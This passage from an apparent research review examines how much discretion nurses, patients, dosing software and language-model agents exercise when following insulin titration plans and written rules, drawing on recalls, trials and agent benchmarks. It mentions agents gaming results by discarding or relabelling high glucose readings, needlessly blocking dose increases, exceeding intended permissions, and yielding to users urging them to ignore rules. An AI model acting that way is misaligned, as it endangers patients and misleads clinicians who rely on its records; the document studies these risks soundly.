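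Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a small child's glucose by 100 mg/dL. At 180, a parent types ".2" to bring it down to 160, but the software reads the entry as 2 units. That dose would lower glucose by 200, which is more than the child's entire reading. The rule for a dose entered by hand is to deliver the amount the user confirms, and the pump follows it. The fault is in the code that read the entry and gave the pump the wrong amount. The parent could catch the mistake on the confirmation screen, but missing it would be an error, not a use of discretion.

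According to the FDA's database entry, the fault occurred when a user changed a dose. So a parent who used their own judgement to lower the suggested dose to a fraction of a unit could accidentally give far more insulin than the calculator had suggested.

The iPhone version later had similar problems. In the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025), the manufacturer warned that the app did not recognise a decimal comma on phones set to a region that uses one, so a dose of 0.1 units could become 1. The company had approval for this app only in the United States, so these users were arguably using it outside its intended conditions, but the regulator gave software design as the cause.

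A second FDA notice, posted in October 2025, concerns a fault that could make the app enter a digit twice if the user held a finger on an entry field to magnify it while tapping a number. If that happened in the field for grams per unit, 8 would become 88, and a 60-gram meal would get about 0.7 units instead of 7.5. Because grams per unit is a setting, the error would affect every meal until someone noticed it, rather than one injection as a doubled digit in a dose would.

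### Sensors that read too low

In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, which patients wear to measure glucose continuously. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* explains that some gave readings below the true glucose level, which could lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem.

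An executor that followed the sample rule correctly would still set the wrong dose if the sensor readings were wrong enough to change the result. Suppose a patient's true fasting levels are 150, 155 and 160, so her dose should go up by 2 units. If the sensor reads 60 too low, the mean appears to be 95 and the dose stays the same. After 27 days of this, she could be 18 units short. If the sensor reads 90 too low, the readings are 60, 65 and 70, and the executor cuts the dose by 4 units.

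Falsely high readings are more immediately dangerous than falsely low ones. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring CGM Sensor Recall* describes an earlier fault in which a small number of Libre 3 sensors gave falsely high readings. Given such readings, the sample rule would keep adding insulin for a patient whose glucose was already in range.

### An order that ran on

The device recalls involve bad code or bad data, but an order that was correct when written can also become wrong when the patient's circumstances change. In *Forgotten Med*, a case on the American patient safety site AHRQ PSNet, a woman moved from a hospital to a nursing facility with her insulin orders unchanged. Her glucose had been 150 to 250 mg/dL in the hospital and was now 90 to 140, so the doctor stopped the regular glucose checks and the insulin doses that depended on them. The doctor overlooked an order for long-acting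 insulin, however, and four days later she became unresponsive, with a glucose of 22.

A nurse who gave the long-acting insulin during those four days was following a valid order. She might have questioned it, but without the regular checks she had little information to prompt her. An agent could be in the same position if a patient stopped sending readings and the plan didn't cover missing data. Continuing the last dose would then be a decision, made either by the agent or in advance by a programmer.

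### Injuries without a denominator

These notices can't show how often dosing goes wrong. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that the recall covered about 3 million sensors. With 860 serious injuries, that is roughly one for every 3,500 sensors. The risk from a faulty reading can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody has published how many of the sensors misread or how many doses people based on their readings. The injury count is also uncertain, because some patients will not have reported an injury and others may have had one that the sensor didn't cause. About 60 of the more than 700 injuries known at the time of HealthDay's report were in the United States, which could reflect where Abbott sold the sensors or how readily people report problems.

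The Omnipod's lost decimal point affected 28,919 devices and led to two reported injuries. Calculating a rate per dose would require knowing how often users typed a dose that began with a decimal point and how often they caught the mistake on the confirmation screen. Even the number of users can be unclear. For the fault with commas, the company counted 122,823 downloads but about 80,000 active users.

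Recall records also leave out unregulated products. None of the apps in the 2015 audit appeared to have completed the basic requirements for medical devices, so a fault in one of them might never have led to a recall. A lack of recalls is poor evidence that a dosing program is safe. The intensive care figures are more useful for estimating error rates because researchers compared a known number of entries, including those that harmed nobody, with the meters.

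### Whether automatic capture removes the choice

Sowan recommends connecting the meter directly to the dosing program, which would prevent most copying errors. It would also stop an agent from slightly altering a reading to get the dose it prefers. But a transcription error usually affects one value, while a faulty sensor can distort every reading in the same direction for days. Averaging three readings reduces the effect of a single mistyped number but doesn't correct a constant error.

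Imported data can also have more influence on the dose. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* describes how the Omnipod 5's calculator uses the sensor's trend as well as its current reading, and can then raise the suggested dose by up to 30% or cut it by up to 100%. A suggested 5 units could become anything from 0 to 6.5 units.

People still make some choices. In *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator*, 25 participants used a calculator that could import sensor data. The typical participant took 91% of doses exactly as the calculator recommended, and 86% of those doses were calculated using the sensor's value and trend. For the rest, the user may have chosen to leave out the sensor data, or the signal may have been missing.

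Glucose sensors don't record what a patient is about to eat, so someone has to estimate the carbohydrates. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients* found significant errors in 56% of patients' carbohydrate estimates for cooked meals. An agent could make the estimate instead, but *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* found that language models also make errors, which would lead to different insulin doses depending on the model. Competent people can reasonably differ by a few grams, so whoever makes the estimate has some discretion as well as room for error.

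In basal titration, automatic capture means the executor no longer chooses which glucose reading to enter, but the executor must still decide whether to trust it. Abbott advises patients to check with a meter when the sensor's readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, and deciding what counts as a mismatch takes judgement. An agent that may not question the sensor will follow a faulty one for weeks, but giving it that freedom also lets it set aside correct readings. The clinician could reduce this discretion by requiring a meter check every Monday and making the agent escalate if the two readings differ by more than a stated amount, though a sensor that failed on Tuesday could still mislead the agent for six days.

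## Randomised trials of people and software following a titration protocol

Logs and error reports show how people and software carry out a protocol, but not whether patients would have done better under a doctor's ordinary care. Randomised trials can test that because they assign patients to each kind of care at random. Most of the diabetes trials measured HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. Many adults with diabetes aim for an HbA1c below 7%.

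### Nurses with a protocol

Shaw, McDuffie and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Nurse-Managed Protocols in the Outpatient Management of Adults*, reviewed 29 studies for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In all of them, nurses adjusted drugs by protocol for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure or heart failure. In the eight studies pooled for HbA1c, with 2,633 patients, the nurses lowered it by 0.4 percentage points more than usual care did. In the ten heart failure trials, about 36 fewer patients per 1,000 died. The journal version, published under the same title in 2014, left out heart failure and covered 18 studies, with the same result for HbA1c.

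Shaw and colleagues also tried to assess how well the nurses followed their protocols, but only two of the 29 studies had any data on this. Those data showed that nurses started or increased certain drugs more often than happened in usual care, but not whether they took the steps the protocol prescribed or consulted a supervisor when they should have. The review suggests that the improved outcomes are indirect evidence of reasonable adherence. This inference seems weak, because a nurse who thought her protocol too cautious and raised doses faster might have had even better results.

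It is also hard to tell how much discretion the protocols left. In most of the studies, the protocol was little more than a titration algorithm, and the journal version lists the limited descriptions of protocols as a weakness. Nurses in 20 of the 29 studies could start a new drug on their own, a much wider power than the sample insulin rule gives. Many also taught patients about their illness, so the protocols may account for only part of the benefit. Schulman (2015), in *In adult outpatients, nurse-managed protocols improve HbA1c levels and blood pressure*, adds that most of the 18 trials in the journal version had a moderate or high risk of bias.

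There is even less evidence on harm, as only one of the 29 studies reported adverse events. In that study, 1.5% of patients in each group had severe hypoglycaemia at the start, rising to 3.1% in the group with nurses and 2.9% in the group without them.

### Patients and doctors with the same algorithm

A comparison with usual care can't separate the effect of a protocol from the effect of who carries it out. An Italian trial came closer by giving patients and doctors the same algorithm. Bonadonna, Giaccari and colleagues (2020), in *Comparable efficacy with similarly low risk of hypoglycaemia*, studied 355 people with type 2 diabetes who had never used insulin. About half adjusted their own basal insulin dose for 24 weeks, and doctors adjusted it for the rest. A nurse taught the first group the algorithm and monitored how they applied it, but did not influence the doses.

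The algorithm used the median of three fasting readings, whereas the sample rule uses the mean. Using the median gives the executor less influence over the dose. If the threshold for an increase is 130 and the readings are 120, 128 and 160, an executor using the mean can prevent an increase by discarding the 160. The median is 128, so the dose would stay the same whether or not the executor discarded the 160. The median also protects against a single mistyped number.

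HbA1c fell by 1.60 points in the group of patients who adjusted their own doses and by 1.49 in the group whose doctors adjusted them. The researchers ruled out a result 0.3 points worse than the doctors', which was the test they had set in advance for calling patient titration "non-inferior". Night-time hypoglycaemia was about equally rare in both groups. There were four severe episodes, one in the patients' group and three in the doctors' group.

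However, the two groups carried out the algorithm somewhat differently. Patients made 2,126 dose changes, or about 12 each, and doctors made 1,679, or about 9 each. Some of this gap comes from the plan, which had doctors adjust doses at scheduled contacts, weekly at first and then every two weeks, while patients could adjust them weekly or as often as every three or four days. Patients who chose the shorter interval were using discretion the plan gave them.

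Final doses averaged 31 units in the patients' group and 29 in the doctors' group, but varied more in the patients' group (standard deviation 17.8 units, against 12.9). Patients may have differed more than doctors in how they applied the algorithm, or a few people in the patients' group may have needed a great deal of insulin. We can't tell which from the published averages.

In both groups, doctors also kept the decision to add another drug or increase an existing one, using their own judgement, if a patient's glucose stayed too high. About 9% of patients in each group got this rescue treatment. So even the patients who ran their own titration had a doctor to step in when more insulin wasn't fixing the problem.

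Two earlier trials, AT.LANTUS and ATLAS, used a different form of insulin and had less reassuring results. According to Bonadonna and colleagues, patients who managed their own titration lowered their HbA1c slightly more than patients whose doctors managed it, but had more hypoglycaemia. This might mean patients apply a rule more aggressively than doctors do. But AT.LANTUS compared two different algorithms, which may explain the difference in that trial.

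### The Stanford voice trial

Nayak and colleagues ran the trial closest to the case of an AI agent confined to a clinician's plan. The 32 participants, recruited from four primary care clinics at Stanford, were adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust once-daily basal insulin. The researchers randomly assigned 16 to a voice program and 16 to usual care for eight weeks.

Before a patient could use the program, their clinician chose a protocol on a web portal, including the starting dose, the target range for fasting glucose and the titration instructions. The patient then talked to an Amazon smart speaker for about two minutes a day, reporting recent glucose readings and insulin use, and the program gave the dose to take. Its rules followed the guidelines of two American endocrinology associations and included emergency steps for very high or low glucose. Patients in usual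 care also got a speaker, but it only reminded them to fill in an online log, and their clinicians adjusted their insulin as usual.

| Outcome over eight weeks | Voice program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients with glucose under control at the end | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Mean change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
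| Mean insulin adherence | 82.9% | 50.2% |
| Mean number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mild hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

"Optimal dose" here means that the patient's average fasting glucose over three days had reached the goal. "Adherence" means that patients took their insulin, according to their own logs, not that the program followed the protocol. The adherence figure for usual care is doubtful because Nayak and colleagues couldn't tell whether a missing log entry meant that the patient had skipped her insulin or had taken it without recording it.

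The program probably did better mainly because it adjusted doses often. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes professional only 1.3 times on average, and for those in usual care, these visits were the only opportunity for diabetes care during the trial. Fasting glucose in the usual-care group got worse, which may exaggerate the program's benefit. The sample was also very small, and the 56-percentage-point gap in the share of patients with controlled glucose had a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 91.

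The small sample matters even more for safety. The program dealt with all 11 mild episodes of hypoglycaemia by lowering the dose, without a clinician, and nobody in either group had a severe episode. But if each patient had a 10% chance of a severe episode in eight weeks, a group of 16 would still have none almost a fifth of the time.

Clinicians changed the protocol for 4 of the 16 patients, once each. Three changes were to settings such as the target range and the maximum dose, and the fourth was a dose increase. The program made about 117 adjustments by itself. This looks like the intended division of labour, with the clinician setting the goal and the program making the adjustments. The 12 unchanged protocols may have suited their patients, or the clinicians may not have looked closely at the data on the portal. A log of how often each clinician opened the portal would help to distinguish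 these explanations.

The designers also settled in advance some questions that a nurse would have had to decide for each patient. For instance, the program adjusted a dose only if the glucose and insulin records met strict conditions. The trial seldom tested how this rule handled missing data, because patients reported data on an average of 50 of the 56 days.

A deterministic program set the doses, not a language model. The trial therefore offers some support for the general arrangement, which the same team later used in UpDoc, but no evidence of how a language model would behave if it read the clinician's plan and worked out the dose itself.

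### Software with more say over the dose

Bigger trials have tested software that relies less on a clinician's plan and more on its manufacturer's. *Automated insulin dosing guidance to optimise insulin management* (Bergenstal, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of d-Nav, a handheld glucose meter that uses patterns in its readings to calculate the next insulin dose. The researchers assigned 181 people with type 2 diabetes either to d-Nav plus support from health professionals or to the same support alone. Over six months, HbA1c fell by 1.0 percentage points with d-Nav and 0.3 without it. Both groups averaged 0.29 episodes of hypoglycaemia a month.

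Healio's *Insulin dosing system associated with 1% HbA1c reduction in type 2 diabetes* (2019) reports that the d-Nav device made 1.1 dose adjustments a week on average, about one in six of which was a decrease. Total daily insulin rose from 0.77 to 1.24 units per kilogram of body weight with d-Nav, and from 0.71 to 0.76 in the comparison group. Bergenstal told Healio that staff had changed doses in the comparison group about a tenth as often, because they lacked the data. As at Stanford, patients seem to have benefited largely because their doses were adjusted regularly.

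Staff set up each device with the patient's existing insulin regimen and dose, and the manufacturer's software chose the steps from there. NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing from the body that assesses treatments for England's health service, describes a later app version that adjusts doses weekly without a professional's approval. The clinician therefore decides less of the plan than at Stanford. But the handheld version measured glucose itself, so nobody had to report a reading. Patients in the trial also had seven contacts with health professionals. In a commentary quoted by Healio, Mark Evans and Rajna Golubic of Cambridge University warn that many services would struggle to provide that many if the system depended on them.

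Patients can also decline what such software recommends. ABC4D is a mealtime insulin calculator for type 1 diabetes that uses case-based reasoning, meaning it adapts its advice based on similar past cases. *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* (2023) analysed data from 33 people who used ABC4D for 12 weeks and an ordinary calculator for another 12, in random order. The typical participant accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and made larger cuts to the insulin ABC4D recommended. Time in the target glucose range did not differ significantly between the two.

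The researchers suggest that ABC4D was less effective because people didn't follow its recommendations. That is plausible, but as with the overrides in intensive care, some of the refusals may have been justified. The trial measured what the software and its users achieved together, so it can't show what would have happened if everyone had taken the recommended doses.

### Trials from 2025 and 2026

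*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) is a review of randomised trials of AI in insulin treatment. The reviewers searched three medical databases up to 24 July 2026 and found seven trials, published between 2020 and 2025, including the Stanford and ABC4D trials. None tested a language model that carried out a clinician's written plan. The reviewers meant to exclude programs that only apply fixed rules, but they included the Stanford program because of its conversational part.

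One of the seven, by Ying and colleagues, compared a machine-learning system with senior endocrinologists for five days in Chinese hospitals. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range with the system and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The system was not confined in the way the Stanford program was, because it calculated its own doses instead of following a clinician's rule, and physicians decided whether to use them. Physicians adopted 98.9% of the recommended doses, which could mean that the doses were nearly always sensible or that the physicians had stopped checking them carefully.

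### How good results can hide discretion

A trial can find excellent results even when the person or software following the protocol has made many discretionary choices, partly because usual care is easy to outperform. In a trial like Stanford's, where fewer than half of the patients in usual care reached their goal within 56 days, even an agent that needlessly blocked some dose increases could look successful.

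Titration also tends to correct itself. Suppose two executors disagree about whether Monday's reading was a fasting one, so one would raise the dose and the other would hold it. If the patient's glucose is still high on Thursday, the second executor will probably raise the dose then. After a month, the patient may be on nearly the same dose with either executor. The disagreement would barely affect her HbA1c, though it might have mattered on a different day.

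A consistent bias would affect the results more, though perhaps not enough for a trial to detect. The Italian researchers' non-inferiority margin of 0.3 points of HbA1c corresponds to about 9 mg/dL of average glucose. An executor that always found a reason to discard the highest reading might leave its patients 5 mg/dL above the clinician's goal, and a large enough trial with the same margin would probably still show it to be non-inferior.

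The choice of outcome can also bias a trial. At Stanford, the program dosed from the glucose readings that patients reported, and for most patients the researchers used those same readings to judge whether the dose was right. This did little harm because the program accepted the readings as reported. But an agent that labelled high readings as non-fasting would bring the recorded average into range sooner and appear to reach the optimal dose faster. HbA1c is a better outcome for such an agent because it comes from a blood sample, not from the agent's record. Nayak and colleagues could not use it because their trial lasted only eight weeks.

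### What a trial would have to measure

To learn how much discretion a protocol leaves, researchers would need to give the same protocol to different people or software and compare the resulting doses as well as the patients' health. The Italian trial did much of this for patients and doctors, but its main results give the number of dose changes in each group, not how many matched the algorithm.

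In another trial that Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed, Kovatchev and colleagues compared doses more directly. They had trained a neural network to imitate an existing insulin pump program, and they ran both at once on the same inputs. The doses differed by an average of only 0.031 units an hour. Patients also spent similar amounts of time in the target range with each program, but that alone would not have shown that the doses were similar. Researchers could test an insulin agent in the same way by giving several agents and nurses the same written plan and the same patient records. Where the doses differed, clinicians who didn't know which agent or nurse had chosen each dose could judge whether it fell within the discretion the plan allowed or deviated from the plan.

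Measuring discretion in data collection would also require a second interviewer. The 16 patients in Stanford's voice group checked in about 800 times between them. If a nurse had independently interviewed the patients on 200 of those occasions, with access to the readings stored in their meters, a program could have computed a second dose from her notes. If 10 of the 200 doses had differed, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between about 3% and 9%, or in a somewhat wider range if the differences came mostly from a few patients. The nurse would need to go first half the time, because a patient who has already been asked whether she felt shaky may answer differently the second time.

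Edge cases would be harder to study this way because they may be rare. If one check-in in 500 raised something the plan didn't cover, such as an operation the next day, the Stanford trial would have contained one or two. Researchers could run a much larger trial to collect more, or write such cases themselves and present them to the agent. Written cases would show how the agent handles these situations but not how often they occur.

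## Experiments with language models that follow written rules

The closest evidence on how a language model would carry out a clinician's plan comes from experiments in which researchers give models a written rule and a case, then compare the answers. Researchers can repeat these experiments thousands of times and so measure disagreement far more precisely than in a small trial. But most of the rules concern how a chatbot should behave or when a company should grant a refund, and none concerns insulin.

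### One rule, five models

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Five other models read 1,000 real conversations between people and chatbots and judged whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85%.

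Those figures make the disagreement look worse than it may be, since one dissenter out of five is enough. If each model independently gave an unusual answer in just 13% of conversations, all five would agree only about half the time. He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, which takes account of how evenly the models split. If p(y) is the share of models that give answer y, the entropy is

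H = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

It is zero when all the models agree. Measured in bits, a four-to-one split scores about 0.72 and a three-to-two split about 0.97.

The researchers then tested 12 instructions on how to read the rules, based on methods that American judges use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or close to it, when they had no such instruction. A clinician could similarly clarify the sample insulin rule by adding that a symptom counts whatever caused it.

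Rewording the rules also made judgments more consistent. He and colleagues tested this with a single model, which applied each of the 12 reading methods in turn. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty had an entropy of 0.265, which fell to 0.027 when the rule said only that replies must not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but part of the improvement probably came from the new rule requiring less. A cake recipe, for example, satisfies the new rule but breaks a literal reading of the original, because it does nothing to oppose torture. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended.

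In the experiment, models gave different answers to the same case. This shows that interpretation gives an executor discretion only if both answers were acceptable, and nobody checked whether they were. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes. The constitution's rules are also much vaguer than "above 130", so the rates are weak evidence of how often models would disagree over a dose.

### Things people say indirectly

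Patients often describe a symptom without naming it. If a patient says she had to sit down and eat some biscuits before she could drive, a nurse would probably ask about low blood sugar, even though the patient hasn't reported shakiness. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested models on a similar problem in Korean customer-support conversations. In 36 of the cases, the rule had an exception and the client mentioned the relevant circumstances only indirectly. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. GPT-5.4 nano read the cases literally about 90% of the time, and two Gemini models did so about half the time.

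Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the literal reading in 78% of verdicts when the rules were in Korean and in 65% when they were in English. Translating a clinic's insulin plan for the software might therefore change how the software applies it, even if the translation is good.

Most of the disagreement between models was systematic. When each model received the same request three times, its agreement with itself was between 0.74 and 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Asking for an explanation before the verdict reduced the differences between models from different companies but did not remove them. So a clinic can't solve the problem just by choosing a model that gives repeatable answers, because choosing a model also means choosing a way of reading the plan, probably without knowing which one.

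### Gaps and conflicts between rules

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much discretion a set of principles leaves to whoever applies it. They used two collections of paired chatbot replies in which people had marked the better or safer reply. For each pair, they took 21 principles one at a time and asked GPT-4o whether the principle favoured one reply, the other or neither.

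A pair has "consensus" if at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other. It has "conflict" if two principles favour different replies, and "indifference" if no principle favours either. The sample insulin rule can produce all three, because it gives a clear answer for most records, but two of its sentences can conflict and it doesn't cover means between 70 and 80. In both collections, 15 to 20% of the pairs had a conflict.

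Where there was consensus, Buyl and colleagues counted how often the people had nevertheless chosen the other reply. They call this share "discretion arbitrariness":

DA = Pr(the choice goes against the consensus | there is a consensus and the chooser has a preference).

The rate was 28.9% in a collection from Anthropic and 14.4% in one from Peking University. Despite the measure's name, choosing against every applicable principle would be a deviation. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a commentary on this work, similarly treats such choices as misreading or ignoring the text. Even calling them deviations may be unfair to the people who made the choices, because they never received the 21 principles, which Buyl and colleagues took from another project.

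The consensus used for comparison is also a problem, because GPT-4o determined it. GPT-4o went against that consensus in less than 1% of cases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% of cases in the Anthropic collection. Some of those 9.3% may have been GPT-4o's mistakes.

Conflicts between principles reveal more about discretion, because the person or model has to choose which one to follow. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed over each of the others. They then compared the models' rankings with the human one, using a measure that is 0% for identical rankings and 100% for reversed ones. GPT-4o scored 35% on the Anthropic collection and 25% on the other. DeepSeek-V3 scored 53% and 16%, so a model's priorities can be close to people's in one setting and quite different in another.

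An insulin agent would need only a simple ranking, which the clinician could supply by adding one sentence saying that a low reading always cancels an increase. Without that sentence, an agent that raised the dose despite a low reading would be setting a policy on low blood sugar. A few records with both a low reading and a high mean would be enough to reveal this.

### A rule among many others

A clinician's plan may be only a small part of what an agent has to follow, because its developer will probably add instructions about privacy, emergencies, tone and what to do when a patient is upset. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply a rule differently when other rules are present. The 57 rules were simplified from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Six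 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 conversations against each rule separately and then against all of them together.

Breaking any one rule breaks the whole set, so judging the rules separately or together should give the same result. If "violated" counts as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0, the verdict on the set should equal the highest of the separate verdicts. The two differed in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules, depending on the model, and in 40 to 80% with all 57. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and advised trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given the full set.

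Some of the increase with more rules is probably arithmetic. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate judgments, it would report at least one false violation in about 2% of conversations with two rules and 44% with 57. But Liao and colleagues also compared the verdicts rule by rule, which avoids this problem. Between 65 and 79% of the rules received significantly different verdicts when judged together than when judged separately, and nearly all the shifts were towards leniency. One of the affected rules told the model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. There was no answer key, so the separate verdicts could have been too harsh rather than the joint ones too lenient.

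Making the models give a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced the inconsistency for three models and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. The models were all judging someone else's conduct, and they might behave differently when they have to act themselves. Still, a developer who tests an insulin agent with a four-sentence plan and then puts the plan into a prompt of several pages should test the agent again.

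### Agents with a policy to follow

Other researchers test whether agents follow a written policy while doing a job. The best known test is τ-bench, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The agent talks with a simulated customer, reads the company's policy and uses software tools to change orders or bookings. The original version has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, according to *CAST* (2026). Its main measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and a patient on insulin would check in far more than eight times.

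*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that some tasks in τ²-bench, which Sierra released in June 2025, require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the policy. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right final state and meet requirements checked in the conversation. An insulin agent would face a similar test if a patient asked for 4 extra units before a birthday party.

Sierra published τ³-bench in March 2026, adding voice conversations and tasks that depend on large collections of company documents. In its banking version, agents have to search the documents to find the right procedure before following it. Sierra initially reported about 63 percentage points of headroom, which puts the best agent near 37%. On the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max has since reached 51.3% and Grok 4.6 50.7%. These scores are low for current models, but an agent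 can fail such a task because it never found the relevant page. A confined insulin agent is given the plan, so its failure rate could be much lower.

*AgentOrca*, which later became SOPBench, used a stricter method. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote every rule twice, in ordinary language for the agent and in code for grading. To pass, an agent had to avoid forbidden actions, leave the database in the same state as the code would, and carry out the required checks in the right order. An agent that guessed a customer was old enough for a driving test would fail even if the guess was correct.

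The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Among early-2025 models, OpenAI's o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 18%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare dropped to 25% when simulated users tried to persuade it to ignore the rules. The later SOPBench version (2025) has more than 900 test cases in seven areas of customer service.

AgentOrca measures deviations from its rules by comparing each run with the code's result. Some of the rules leave the agent a choice, such as whether to check a customer's identity by password or by social security number, but the pass rate doesn't show which option it took. An agent could score 100% and still use a great deal of discretion when following a plan that contained the words "any symptoms".

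### Right result, wrong procedure

In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assessed what agents achieved separately from how they achieved it. They wrote 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields and ran seven models on each, for 840 runs. In one task, a customer phones a bank to dispute a payment. The agent must file the dispute, tell the customer that the bank wants the complaint in writing, and give the address.

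The agents got the right result in 69% of runs, but they both got the right result and followed the required procedure in only 14%. The best model, GLM-5.1, did both in 22% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 21%. In healthcare, where the agents struggled even to get the right result, they did both in only 3 of 140 runs. The seven models did not include the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better.

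A language model judged some of the procedural requirements, such as whether an agent had made a misleading promise. An expert checked it on 120 runs and agreed with it on 88% of them. Based on the figures, the judge passed about 33 runs and the expert 27, so the judge was slightly too generous. But the researchers had used the same runs to improve the judge, so it might do worse on new ones.

These failures happened even though an agent could only prepare a draft, which ordinary software submitted once the customer had confirmed the details. The software could ensure that confirmation came before submission, but not that the agent gave the customer the required notice. Likewise, a program that computes insulin doses can enforce the three-day interval but can't make the agent ask about symptoms properly. If an agent skipped the question and the patient had no symptoms, she would still get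 the right dose, and a trial that measured only her glucose would count this as a success.

Developers don't necessarily want models to treat their instructions as complete. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI describes instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and asks its models to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, within firm limits and under human oversight. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents had sometimes taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had intended. Most users benefit when a model uses judgement to fill gaps in its instructions, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot lacked that judgement when it knocked over the vase. But a clinician who wants the agent to stop at a gap in the plan should say so in the plan, because a general-purpose model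 may otherwise try to fill the gap.

### Letting a program apply the guideline

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, describe a system called MedDEx that takes the application of the rules away from the language model. It works in three steps:

1. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of facts that the guideline needs.
2. A deterministic program works out anything that follows from those facts, such as the stage of a cancer, and goes through the guideline to find the permitted options.
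3. The model writes the recommendation, choosing only among those options.

In one case, surgeons had removed a 1.8-centimetre lung tumour with a mutation in the EGFR gene, and one of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer. The model extracted these facts. The program computed the stage and selected the guideline's branch for treatment after surgery. The model then recommended at least three years of the drug osimertinib, as the patient's doctor had. Another system, LCAgent, missed the cancerous node and so got the stage wrong.

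Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with the same models working alone on two tests. MEGA-CDP has 7,458 cases, each requiring a conclusion drawn from a guideline. MedGUIDE has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on decision trees.

| Test | Model | Model alone | With MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP (agreement with the correct conclusion) | Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 96.3% |
| MEGA-CDP (agreement with the correct conclusion) | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3% | 92.2% |
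| MedGUIDE (correct answers) | Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 69.7% |
| MedGUIDE (correct answers) | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.7% | 69.3% |

The program helped a lot on MEGA-CDP but hardly at all on MedGUIDE. Lu and colleagues explain that on MedGUIDE the program often left several options open, so the model still had to choose. Both models are small, with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A leading model might apply a guideline much better by itself, in which case the program would improve consistency more than accuracy.

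Another test gave a model and the program the same facts about lung cancer patients and had each choose the treatment category. The program matched the category in the doctors' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model matched it in 59.5% when the guideline's rules were written into its instructions. It matched in 58.3% when asked to reason step by step, and adding nine worked examples lowered this to 35.4%.

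### What is left in the reading

The program's advantage depends on the facts it receives. Lu and colleagues left the deterministic program and its rules unchanged and gradually replaced its inputs with less structured ones. With the full system, the chosen category matched the doctors' plans 67.0% of the time. Without the stage calculator and the separate request for staging facts, agreement fell to 54.5%. When the model instead supplied a free-text summary of the patient and its own estimate of the stage, agreement fell to 24.7%.

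Not all of this drop reflects discretion. Even with MedDEx, Qwen3-8B got the exact cancer stage right in only 32% of English records, up from 3% without it, and most of the remaining failures were probably errors. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model still judges whether a clinical condition holds. For example, some branches of the lung cancer guideline apply only if the disease has progressed after earlier treatment. If a radiologist wrote that a nodule was "slightly more prominent", one careful doctor might record progression and another might wait for the next scan, and that choice determines which treatments the program offers.

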